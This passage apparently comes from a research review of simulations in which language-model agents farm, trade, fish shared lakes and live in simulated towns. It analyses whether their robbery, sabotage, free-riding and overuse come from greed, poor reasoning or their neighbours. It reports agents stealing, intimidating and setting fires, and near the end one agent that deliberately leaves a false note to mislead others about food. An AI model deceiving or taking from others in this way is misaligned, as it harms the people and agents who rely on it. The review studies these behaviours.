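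The program gave each agent numbers for aggressiveness and covetousness, but changing these numbers barely changed what the agents did. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model may respond weakly to single words or phrases. Every agent in every run also received several paragraphs about self-interest, glory and suspicion of others, so the study cannot show how much the agents would have robbed without those paragraphs.

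The peace that followed has a similar problem. A subordinate could not refuse its superior or act against it, and once all agents had submitted to the same ruler, no outsiders remained to rob. Some subordinates must still have robbed each other, because one percent of actions were robberies that the victim resisted, and nobody could resist the ruler. But robbery fell mostly because the software and the instructions took away targets.

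Deterrence may account for some of the drop too. Agents were warned that a superior would punish anyone who robbed its subordinates, but they had no action for punishing, only for farming, robbing, trading and donating. If fear held agents back, it came from the prompt, since they had never seen anyone punished. To separate the threat's effect from that of the other rules, an experimenter would have to withdraw the threat partway through a run and see whether robbery returned. *PAVE* (2026), a later simulation of rule-breaking, reviews several studies of authority among language-model agents and finds that none tried this.

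A defender of the experiment can argue that economic theorists also start by assuming selfish agents, then work out what they will do under different rules, and that writing the assumption into a prompt is no worse than writing it into an equation. This is a reasonable defence of the method, and in the revised paper Dai and colleagues claim only that a social contract can arise from the drives and constraints they built in. But because the study assumes selfishness, it offers little evidence about where selfishness comes from. A study of that question would need to change the agents' goal and keep everything else the same.

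### One sentence about the goal

*The Energy Society* places five agents in a 30-round economy where thinking uses up energy, and tests two versions of their instructions. One tells each agent to maximise its own energy, and the other tells it to maximise the total energy of all agents.

The energy cost of a model call is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model generates and S is its size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units of energy and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. To earn energy, agents answer multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same question share the reward. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until another agent donates some.

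The table shows the baseline results over five runs under each goal. Donations are shares of each agent's own actions.

| Model | Donations, selfish goal | Donations, group goal | Runs with a shutdown, selfish / group | Energy earned per unit spent, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0% | 29% | 0% / 40% | 1.39 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0% | 3% | 0% / 0% | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 9% | 0% / 20% | 1.42 |
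| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 13% | 100% / 100% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% | 0.38 |

No agent donated under the selfish goal, but four of the five models did under the group goal, with Gemma4-E4B spending 29 percent of its actions on donations. This pattern held across variants of the experiment, except that in two of them, one without discussion and one without memory, a single agent donated in about 1 percent of its actions despite the selfish goal. Because the models and payoffs were the same in both conditions, this is much cleaner evidence for the effect of goals than anything in *Artificial Leviathan*.

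The group goal wasn't enough by itself to make agents donate. When the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent shut down, and no agent donated under either goal. The agents used donations to revive others and seldom to even out wealth.

The changed sentence altered what the agents tried to do, but their judgement of what would work remained poor, and they did not pursue the group goal very well. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which earned back about half or less of the energy they spent, even when they were looking after themselves. Reviving them kept more agents active, but on average it reduced the total energy that the agents were instructed to maximise. Two of the donors sometimes shut down as a result of donating.

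The agents could not rob, so the nearest thing to taking was sabotage. In one variant, an agent could pay 10 units to make a job yield nothing to anyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, and only under the selfish goal. It chose sabotage four times, which made up 8 percent of its actions.

A selfish agent had no reason to sabotage anyone, so this result doesn't show restraint. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the round, which could otherwise have earned it up to 800 units. It also brought the saboteur no energy, and the goal was to have as much energy as possible, not more than the others. In *Artificial Leviathan*, agents were ranked against their neighbours, so an agent could gain from a neighbour's loss. A fair test of sabotage would need a goal of that kind, or a job that becomes more valuable when a rival cannot do it.

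Agents were more willing to be selfish when it did not use up an action. Before each round's decisions, every agent recommended an action to every other agent. Under the selfish goal, agents more often recommended the same job to several others, who would have to split the reward, and avoided that job themselves. Some also asked for donations. The agents' actions alone showed almost no selfish behaviour towards other agents.

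All five models are small by current standards, and with five runs per condition, the smaller differences between them could easily be due to chance. The study also used only one wording for each goal. One agent's donations rose from none to 29 percent of its actions, which is harder to dismiss, but this change may depend on how literally small models follow instructions.

### Threats of punishment

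If payoffs matter, the prospect of punishment should reduce taking. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,000 simulated people. Each had a profile listing age, income, education and other details. A language model chose whether that person would borrow money, steal the bag or walk away on seeing a luxury handbag they could not afford.

With no mention of punishment in the prompt, the Qwen2.5-72B model chose theft for 1.16 percent of people in a simulated developed country. Adding that legal consequences were unlikely raised the rate sharply. The rate fell as the stated penalty increased, reaching zero at one to two years in prison.

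The pattern matches what deterrence theory predicts, but the prompt asked the model to simulate the decision of a person with the given profile rather than decide for itself. The result therefore shows that the model's output reflects people's fear of prison. An agent that stood to lose its own energy or money might respond differently to the same threat. The model also portrayed criminals crudely. Every simulated thief in that country used drugs, and the model chose theft for 41 percent of people with exposure to gangs.

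A smaller simulation in the same paper more closely resembles a working economy. A company whose goal was profit employed three workers for four months, with DeepSeek-Chat making the decisions. The company cut wages and safety spending where it could, and when new laws blocked one way of doing so, it looked for another. Workers' welfare averaged 67.5 points where laws could develop and 58.8 where there were none. With six runs per setting and standard deviations of 7.2 and 11.8, the difference could be due to chance. When the experimenters made the courts corrupt by reversing 70 percent of decisions in the workers' favour, the workers filed about half as many lawsuits, while the company used the courts to get its way and filed five times as many.

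Other experiments give deterrence less support. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses language-model agents to repeat a study in which people contribute to a group and can pay to punish one another. Punishment sustained contributions among the people but slightly lowered them among the agents. The agents also did not seem to retaliate, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt in the next. A sanction that works on people by making them expect a response may have little effect on agents that don't track who punished them.

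Models may also differ in whether they choose enforcement. *PAVE* describes an experiment from 2025 in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. Models trained to reason at length chose the institution without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated. Both groups faced the same choice, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference.

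### A town economy with no way to steal

The simulations described so far gave their agents an explicit goal and reminded them of it at every step. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary business. It put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, where they earned wages and bought food, and some owned one of 762 businesses. The main language model was Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks, and one lasted 26 weeks.

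The agents in the town produced and traded without robbing one another, but this is no evidence that they were honest, because they had little chance to rob. Of their 19 tools, the ones that Regmi and colleagues name let an agent move around, buy food, set prices, start a shift, pay another agent, use its memory and hold conversations. None of these lets an agent take money or goods from an unwilling owner. Fraud or extortion would also have been difficult, because 97 percent of invitations to talk failed, mostly due to a limit on conversations.

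Regmi and colleagues made production in the town more profitable by raising the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, from one every two hours to six an hour. Business revenue rose by a factor of 4.62. Because the program recorded every payment, they could split this increase into two factors. The number of businesses making sales rose by a factor of 1.50, and revenue per selling business rose by a factor of 3.07.

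The businesses then passed little of this money on as wages. Total wages were only 3 percent higher, a difference that chance could explain, and fell from 90 percent of revenue to 20 percent. Owners hardly ever changed their prices. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 tool calls and repriced only 0.3 percent of the items on sale.

Cash given directly to the agents hardly circulated either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80. After 13 simulated days, the recipients still held 96.7 percent of the money. By two estimates, they had spent 3 to 4 percent of it, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. The paper does not define how much an agent needs, so these savings cannot be classed as hoarding.

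These results fit poorly with the view that agents follow payoffs. A selfish owner with a shop full of tourists should have tried to charge more. In *Artificial Leviathan* and *The Energy Society*, agents were given instructions on what to maximise, and their behaviour followed those instructions more closely than it followed the best available return. In the town, payoffs changed a great deal, but most owners never used the tool that would have let them profit from the change. The design may partly explain this, since menus started with fixed prices and nothing prompted owners to review them.

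Changing the model made more difference. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same, every outcome they measured shifted. Median wealth fell by 23 percent and inequality rose by about 6 percent. The rate of failed economic actions also more than doubled, so some of the shift may have come from agents using the tools badly. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but a test with six pairs of runs could have missed a modest one.

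Regmi and colleagues suggest testing their account of why the money stopped by reminding the agents that raising wages is an option after a busy shift. If the reminder were enough to get money flowing to workers, inattention would explain the agents' earlier failure to respond. The researchers have not yet run this test.

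## The view that overuse of a shared resource is a failure of reasoning and coordination

Agents may empty a shared stock because they misjudge how fast it regrows or fail to agree on a limit, rather than because they are greedy. In terms of the conflict model, the problem would then be the quality of their choices, and their reluctance to take would matter much less. This explanation suits overuse better than seizure, because an agent that overuses a stock often destroys its own future income, while a thief can gain from a theft without any calculation.

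### Three versions of one dilemma

Most of this evidence comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). It gives five copies of the same language model a shared resource to manage for up to 12 months.

In the fishery version, the agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses permanently.

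In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of shared grass, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the pollution version, each pallet of goods that a factory owner produces pollutes 1 percent of a shared river. Both versions use the same mathematics as the fishing version. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards greed or cooperation. Later studies have added elected leaders, laws written by the agents or unequal rights to the stock to this basic game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) labels the relationships between the fishermen.

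### What overuse costs the agent that does it

Five agents who catch 10 tons each leave 50 tons in the lake, which double to 100, so they can continue forever. The table shows what happens if they catch a little more, assuming they evenly split whatever is left in the last month.

| Monthly catch per agent | Fish at the start of each month | Total catch per agent in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 every month | 120 |
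| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30, then none | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40, then none | 32 |
| 20 | 100, then none | 20 |

An agent that cheats alone also catches less in the end, as long as the others do not change their behaviour. If four agents each catch 10 tons a month and the fifth catches 11, the lake runs out in the sixth month, and the fifth agent catches at most 66 tons in total instead of 120. Emptying the lake makes sense only if the agents know in advance which month is the last.

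This calculation changes with what an agent expects the others to do. If it is sure that the other four will catch 13 tons each and use up the lake whatever it does, its best choice is to take the remaining 48 tons in the first month. The agent has then reasoned correctly, even though the group has failed to coordinate.

Distinguishing error from greed requires a two-part test. The first part is to check whether the taker did worse by its own goal than it could have, given what the others did. The second is to give the agents better reasoning or information, without changing their goals or payoffs, and check whether the overuse stops. A greedy agent that profits from overuse should continue even after it understands the payoffs.

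### Scores from 2024 and from 2026

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions, for 15 runs per model. The results come from models that their makers have long since replaced.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
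| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Most of the eight weakest models emptied the resource in the first month and got 20 units per agent, a sixth of what they would have got with restraint. Under the first part of the test, this counts as failure rather than successful greed. The agents also did better in the fishery than in the pasture or on the river. Greed doesn't explain this difference, since the payoffs are equivalent. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think about only one quantity, fish, whereas a shepherd must relate sheep to grass.

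The closest results for newer models come from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which used the fishery with one added rule. Each agent must get 7 units of fish per round or starve, so the five agents need 35 in total from a lake that can supply 50. The table covers the runs in which agents could talk but not pass laws, with five runs per model.

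| Model | Runs with a survivor after 12 rounds | Runs in which nobody starved and the lake lasted | Rounds in which the group caught too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 21.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 23.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
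| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of these models are their makers' smaller ones, and most manage the lake at least some of the time. The crudest overuse has nearly disappeared. GovSim's original measure, as Rehm describes it, is the share of harvest decisions in which one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably catch. That share was 10.8 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 and never rose above 1.08 percent in Rehm's runs.

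Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, and its result fits poorly with the disposition view. Its smaller predecessor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, took almost nothing in the starvation and power-grid experiments. In the lake experiment, Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round and lost the resource after 2.6 rounds on average, with about 26 units each of the 84 they needed to survive the run.

Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite direction. Its groups never caught too much, yet on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end. The others starved even though the lake could have fed all five. A greedy agent has no reason to catch too little, but an agent that handles quantities badly could easily catch too little or too much.

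Rehm also ran a version in which the lake's capacity falls from 100 to 65, so that the early surplus just covers the later shortfall. Only 5 percent of these runs avoided both starvation and collapse. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a perfect record in the stable lake, lost the shrinking one in the eighth round every time. It caught an average of about 35 units per round, or 7 per agent, the same as in the stable lake. The model appears to have settled on a sensible catch and kept to it after the capacity had fallen.

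Higher scores can also reflect an easier game. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 agents all preserved a common pool in five runs out of five. The payoffs in that game favour restraint far more strongly, because a group earns the highest total by extracting nothing.

### Discussion and a hint

If overuse comes from poor reasoning, helping agents reason should reduce it. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The sentence was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Adding it lengthened survival by four months on average and raised the catch by 29 units per agent.

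The hint includes both a question and its answer, the sustainable amount, which the program fills in. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives the hint's wording and the reason for using it, which is that agents may be unable to foresee the long-term results of their catches. Giving the number to a model that cannot work out the limit would help it. But a model trained to follow instructions might also read the hint as a request to hold back, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

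Piatti and colleagues also gave the models 150 problems testing each of four skills and compared their scores with how long they survived. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch without group discussion accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival between models. Accuracy at working out the sustainable limit while forming a belief about the other agents accounted for 82 percent. Even the best model chose a sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time when it decided on its own.

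These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Eight of the 13 models in the main results survived for less than two months, so the pattern depends heavily on the other five. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, and the skill with the highest correlation is nearly the same as playing the game.

Overuse also rose by 22 percent when the researchers removed discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10 percent. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Through discussion, one agent can correct another's arithmetic, and a promise to catch 10 tons can give the others a reason to expect restraint. Removing discussion therefore cannot show whether the agents lacked sound reasoning or a reason to trust each other's restraint.

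Goals also mattered. In another experiment, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, which could be chance with so few runs, but average gain per agent fell by nearly half, from 66 to 34.8 units.

### The lake without discussion

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed only how the agents reason. They removed all communication and ran 50 games in each version of GovSim, using one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each agent knew only its own label, from A0 to A4, and what it could see of the game.

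In the simplest method, the agent thinks about the situation and picks the most useful action. In a second, it predicts what the others will do and then chooses its best response. In the researchers' own method, the agent considers whether the scene already assigns each agent a part, and whether the agents need to work on the same thing together, divide it or take turns. Survival in the table is the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, not the share of runs that reached the end, so these figures are not comparable with the 2024 survival rates.

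| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% | 26.5% |
| Predict the others and respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Work out the division from the scene | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |

Predicting what the other agents would do helped very little outside the fishery. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. In one variant, where agents infer the others' intentions, the river collapsed in the first month of all 50 games. This resembles the case of the four agents catching 13 tons each, except that here the bad expectations helped cause the collapse.

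The large improvement, with the model and payoffs unchanged, strongly supports the reasoning view. But besides improving reasoning, the successful method describes the agents as a team and includes an instruction to split a contested resource into separate shares, which comes close to an instruction to cooperate. When the researchers removed the part about sharing and dividing, survival fell to 67.9 percent. This was still far higher than under the simplest method, so the instruction to divide cannot account for the whole gain.

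### Agents that cut off their own electricity

*Draining the Energy Commons* tests more carefully whether takers lose by their own standards. Four copies of a model each run a small electricity supply. Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needs 10 at night, so the group is 11 short each round. Agents can draw on a shared reserve, contribute to it, save energy in their own batteries or switch off some of their demand. They cannot communicate, and each agent's goal is to keep its own electricity running.

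The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrows by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the rate of regrowth. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The researchers changed only r, so that this maximum was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours, and ran each model ten times for 24 rounds at each level.

The reserve gap measures the reserve's average shortfall below half full. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

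| Model | Maximum regrowth 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

The agents kept the reserve healthy as long as it could replace what they needed. In the scarcest setting, it was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Even there, the reserve at full health fell only 1.83 kilowatt-hours per round short of what the agents needed, and they could have closed the gap if each had switched off less than half a kilowatt-hour of its 10. Instead, they protected their supply early on and had to buy energy from the outside grid later, with between 93 and 99 percent of it bought in the second half of the run.

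To test whether selfishness could explain this, the researchers calculated what purely self-interested users would do. If such users value each round's service at 95 percent of the previous round's, they preserve the reserve in every setting. If they value it at 90 percent, they deplete it about as badly as the language models did. So self-interest alone was not enough to cause the depletion. The researchers call the depletion self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve still depended on it in later rounds.

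The agents did not know how long the run would last, so these figures may reflect their guesses about its length rather than impatience. Valuing the next round at 90 percent of the current one is mathematically the same as expecting a 10 percent chance that each round is the last, which gives an average run of ten rounds. The three models' results match values between 90 and 92 percent, which correspond to an expected run of 10 to 12.5 rounds. An agent that guessed a length in this range would have planned well given its guess, but the guess was wrong.

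Raising the reasoning effort in the scarcest setting had mixed results. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT-5.4-mini's rose slightly, to 0.463, and Grok's barely changed, with neither model's change statistically significant. If the failure were only one of calculation, more reasoning should have helped all three. The researchers note that poor planning, an incomplete understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the pattern, and their experiment does not distinguish among them.

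### When agents have to discover the rules

Agents in GovSim are told how the fish reproduce, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld the payoff rules from their agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch for a given effort is proportional to the stock. Each agent consumes a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings run out. Agents see how some of the others are doing, can pay to punish one, and vote on a common rule.

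The fish stock regrew slowly in a harsh environment (r = 0.2) and faster in a rich one (r = 0.6). The agents began with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. Some groups mixed the two. Each condition had ten trials of up to 50 rounds, and a trial ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

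In the harsh environment, the larger models lasted longer with altruistic norms than with selfish ones, while smaller models collapsed early with both. In the rich environment, several smaller models did better with selfish norms, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved, like the Mistral agents in Rehm's lake. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich environment. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious catches and lasted about 30 rounds.

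The choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival in the rich environment, while the mix of altruistic and selfish norms accounted for 2 percent. The ability to find a workable catch evidently mattered more than good intentions. That ability involves more than arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 kept testing slightly different levels of effort while GPT-4o hardly changed its own, and this difference could reflect caution as much as intelligence.

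The experiments also removed agents' means of coordinating. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Learning from others without voting raised this only to 17.6, partly because agents copied neighbours who were doing well by overfishing. Voting alone raised it to 27.1, and to 38.2 in groups that began with selfish norms. Having a common rule to follow was enough to keep many of the selfish groups going, even though they had not become altruistic.

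### Large groups and overuse that pays

All of these games use small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 256 by having each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The programs played the games, so the models did not have to decide in every round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in all, half in response to a selfish instruction and half to a collective one.

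In this version of the common-pool game, an agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. Gemini's strategies preserved the resource well in groups of four, even with selfish instructions. In groups of 64, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare when every strategy had a collective instruction and there were no selfish members. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size, so the failure came from how Gemini's strategies handled a large group.

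Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone earning more. With groups of four, 56 percent of the users ended up with collective instructions, and users achieved 91 percent of the possible welfare in the common-pool game. With groups of 64, 19 percent ended up with collective instructions, and welfare fell to 15 percent.

The regrowth rule explains why selfish instructions spread in the larger groups. Suppose that every agent but one always takes the restrained share, for the 20 rounds of the game. Stock that starts a round at S, as a fraction of capacity, becomes

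S′(3 − 2S′), where S′ = S(n − 1)/(2n)

with n agents in the group. Working this through round by round, the lone overuser earns about 15 percent more than it would by joining in the restraint if the group has four members, and 97 percent more if it has 64. Each of the other agents loses 42 percent in the small group and under 2 percent in the large one.

An agent profits from overuse in these economies, but not from taking an extra ton of fish in GovSim, because the harvest rules differ. A GovSim agent that catches a fixed tonnage keeps taking the same amount as the stock shrinks. The agents in these economies take a fraction of the stock, so their catches shrink with it and the stock can settle at a lower level. An agent may therefore overuse a large commons without making an error, and teaching it the arithmetic would only make the advantage clearer.

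### Where better reasoning can mean giving less

Public goods games make this conflict sharper, because a free-rider keeps its own money while sharing in what the others pay for. The free-rider withholds a contribution rather than taking from a stock, but the temptation is similar. In Willis and colleagues' version, each of four agents has one unit per round, and the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. An agent that contributes its unit therefore gets only half a unit back from that contribution. If all four contribute, each ends with 2 units. If one free-rides, it ends with 2.5 units and the other three end with 1.5 each.

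Free-riding is the better choice within any single round, whatever the others do, so a model that reasons well might free-ride more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Reasoning models also free-ride in the experiment that *PAVE* describes.

The finding contradicts any general claim that better reasoning makes agents cooperate, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that reasoning reduces overuse when overuse harms the agent responsible. DeepSeek-R1's long survival in Gupta and colleagues' rich environment and Gemini's improvement with more reasoning effort both fit the narrower claim, but the unchanged results of GPT-5.4-mini and Grok do not.

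The two kinds of game are harder to tell apart when rounds are repeated. A free-rider gains half a unit in the round when it stops contributing, but if the other three then stop too, it gets 1 unit in every later round instead of 2. Counting free-riders doesn't show whether a reasoning model saw its advantage or overlooked its partners' response, so an experimenter would need to compare the model's earnings over the whole game with what it would have earned by contributing with the same partners.

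## The view that taking depends on the other agents and on who holds power

In most of the experiments so far, all the agents in a world ran on the same language model, so changing the model also changed every agent's neighbours. A fourth view is that how much an agent takes depends strongly on the group as well as on the agent itself. An agent may share with generous neighbours but steal from thieves. It may also take a fair share when all the agents have equal power, but take everything once it has the right to. If this view is correct, agents with the same model, goal and resources should take different amounts when their neighbours or their powers change.

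The conflict model already predicts some of this dependence on other agents. In the worked example with 100 units each and m = 1, agent 1's best reply to an opponent that puts F₂ units into fighting is √(200F₂) − F₂. It should fight with 18 units if the opponent fights with 2, and with 50 if the opponent fights with 50. An agent can therefore become much more aggressive when its opponents are aggressive, even if its reluctance to take stays the same.

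Retaliation can widen such differences. If each theft provokes an average of 0.5 further thefts, ten unprovoked thefts lead to a total of 20. If each provokes 0.8, the total is 50. Two populations whose members are equally unlikely to steal first could therefore end up with very different amounts of theft.

### Five towns and their crimes

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, released in May 2026, placed ten agents together for weeks in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall and a police station. Each agent had its own goals and a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. The agents lost energy over time and had to act to earn more. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents' roughly 120 tools included ones for punching, intimidating and setting fires.

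The company ran five towns in parallel for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In each of four towns, all ten agents used the same language model, and the fifth town used a mixture of models.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Outcome | Crimes per starting agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising on day 15 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town ended after about 4 days | 4.6 |
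| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents died within 7 days | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 | 0 |

The last column divides each total by ten agents and by the number of days the town lasted. Grok's agents offended just as often as Gemini's, but their town ended sooner, so its total was far lower. GPT-5 Mini's low figure is weak evidence of restraint, because its agents did too little to stay alive and so may have had few occasions to offend. The Claude town was the only one that survived with no recorded crimes.

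None of these figures measures the rate of taking, because the totals combine theft with arson and assault, which need not transfer anything to the attacker.

Emergence AI ran each town several times but published figures from only one representative run. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but each town's general pattern stayed the same. It does not present the results as causal claims about the models.

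The four single-model towns fit the disposition view and the population view equally well. Each agent in the Gemini town, for example, ran on Gemini and had nine Gemini neighbours, so comparing these towns can't separate the influence of an agent's own model from that of its neighbours. The mixed town is more informative.

### Claude agents in mixed company

Agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town, but agents running on the same model committed none in a town where every agent ran on that model. Emergence AI mentions intimidation and theft, and concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

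The mixed town's total is weak evidence on whether taking depends on the other agents. If each of the four models had supplied a quarter of the agents and offended at the same rate as in its own town, there would have been about 340 crimes in 15 days. There were 352. The company suggests that mixing may have partly held back escalation, but the total is close to what we would expect if mixing had no effect. Seven agents also died before the end, leaving fewer to offend, so mixing may even have increased offending.

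The change in the Claude agents is better evidence, but it has several possible explanations. They may have become less reluctant to take because they came to see theft as normal. Or they may have been as reluctant as before and stolen only from agents that had stolen from them. Some of their violence may also have been self-defence.

Checking whom an agent robs would help to separate these explanations. An agent that robs only those who robbed it is probably retaliating, while one that also robs peaceful neighbours has probably learned a new norm. An experimenter could also move an offender, with its memories, into an all-Claude town, where retaliation should stop but a newly learned norm should persist for a while.

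Taking may depend on the other agents because agents tend to go along with one another. In the all-Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent were in favour, which the company likens to rubber-stamping. Agents that go along with nearly everything would keep a peaceful town peaceful, but they might also go along with theft where it is common.

### Theft on a grid

*TerraLingua* provides a cleaner comparison because its main experiments change the social conditions and keep the language model fixed. They start with 20 agents, all running on a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step, regains energy by stepping on food, and lives for at most 100 steps.

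An agent can spend its turn giving energy to a nearby agent or taking energy from it. The action menu has no option to defend, so decisiveness plays no part here, just as it played none in the starvation trials. Unlike in those trials, theft uses up a turn that the agent could have spent foraging. The usual instructions set no goal and tell agents they are free to cooperate, compete or fight.

One exchange between two agents, being11 and being14, illustrates retaliation. At step 3, being11 announced, "Taking another 5 energy from being14. Observing results." In the same step, being14 took energy from being11 and called this self-defence. Two steps later, being14 warned that it would defend itself again, while being11 wrote a public record of the mutual thefts. Then being11 moved away to avoid conflict, and being14 threatened countermeasures if being11 tried anything else. Curiosity rather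 than hunger seems to have motivated being11, and being14's response was apparently enough to make it leave.

Such conflicts were rare in every condition. Agents often shared energy, even though the researchers had given most of them scores for personality traits such as honesty and dominance, partly to offset the cooperative habits that language models learn in training.

To compare conditions, the researchers had another language model read the logs and tag behaviours such as aggression, which it defined as sustained hostility. The tags don't count thefts, but a separate tally of the agents' actions shows in which condition they took energy most often.

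Agents could normally leave notes on the grid for others to read, edit or carry away. In that condition, they could still write notes, but nobody could read them afterwards. Agents took energy from one another far more often than in any other condition. Aggression was also highest, at 0.12 tags per agent, or about one for every eight agents.

The language model and the scarcity of food were the same as in the main version, so this result supports the population view. According to the researchers, agents without readable notes could not build up shared plans and rules, so they competed directly. But agents that could not pick up or edit notes also had more turns for everything else, including theft. A fairer measure would be thefts as a share of the actions that do not involve notes.

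More taking did not destroy these populations. They lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version.

In the version with abundant, evenly spread food, agents were more aggressive and defended territory more than in most other versions, with 0.093 aggression tags per agent. These agents also remembered 20 steps instead of one, but aggression was lower in another version that combined the longer memory with scarce food. One agent in the abundant world recorded that it had taken 20 units from another to assert its dominance.

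Hunger does not easily explain this result. It also departs from the simple conflict model, in which making everyone more productive leaves the share of effort spent on fighting unchanged. The researchers suggest that agents with enough to eat had less need to cooperate and were able to defend an area. The difference may not hold up, because each version had only five runs and a language model assigned the tags.

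A count of thefts would also miss some competition. One agent left a false note warning that food was sparse in the south, and its reasoning shows that it hoped to keep the area to itself.

### The right to take everything

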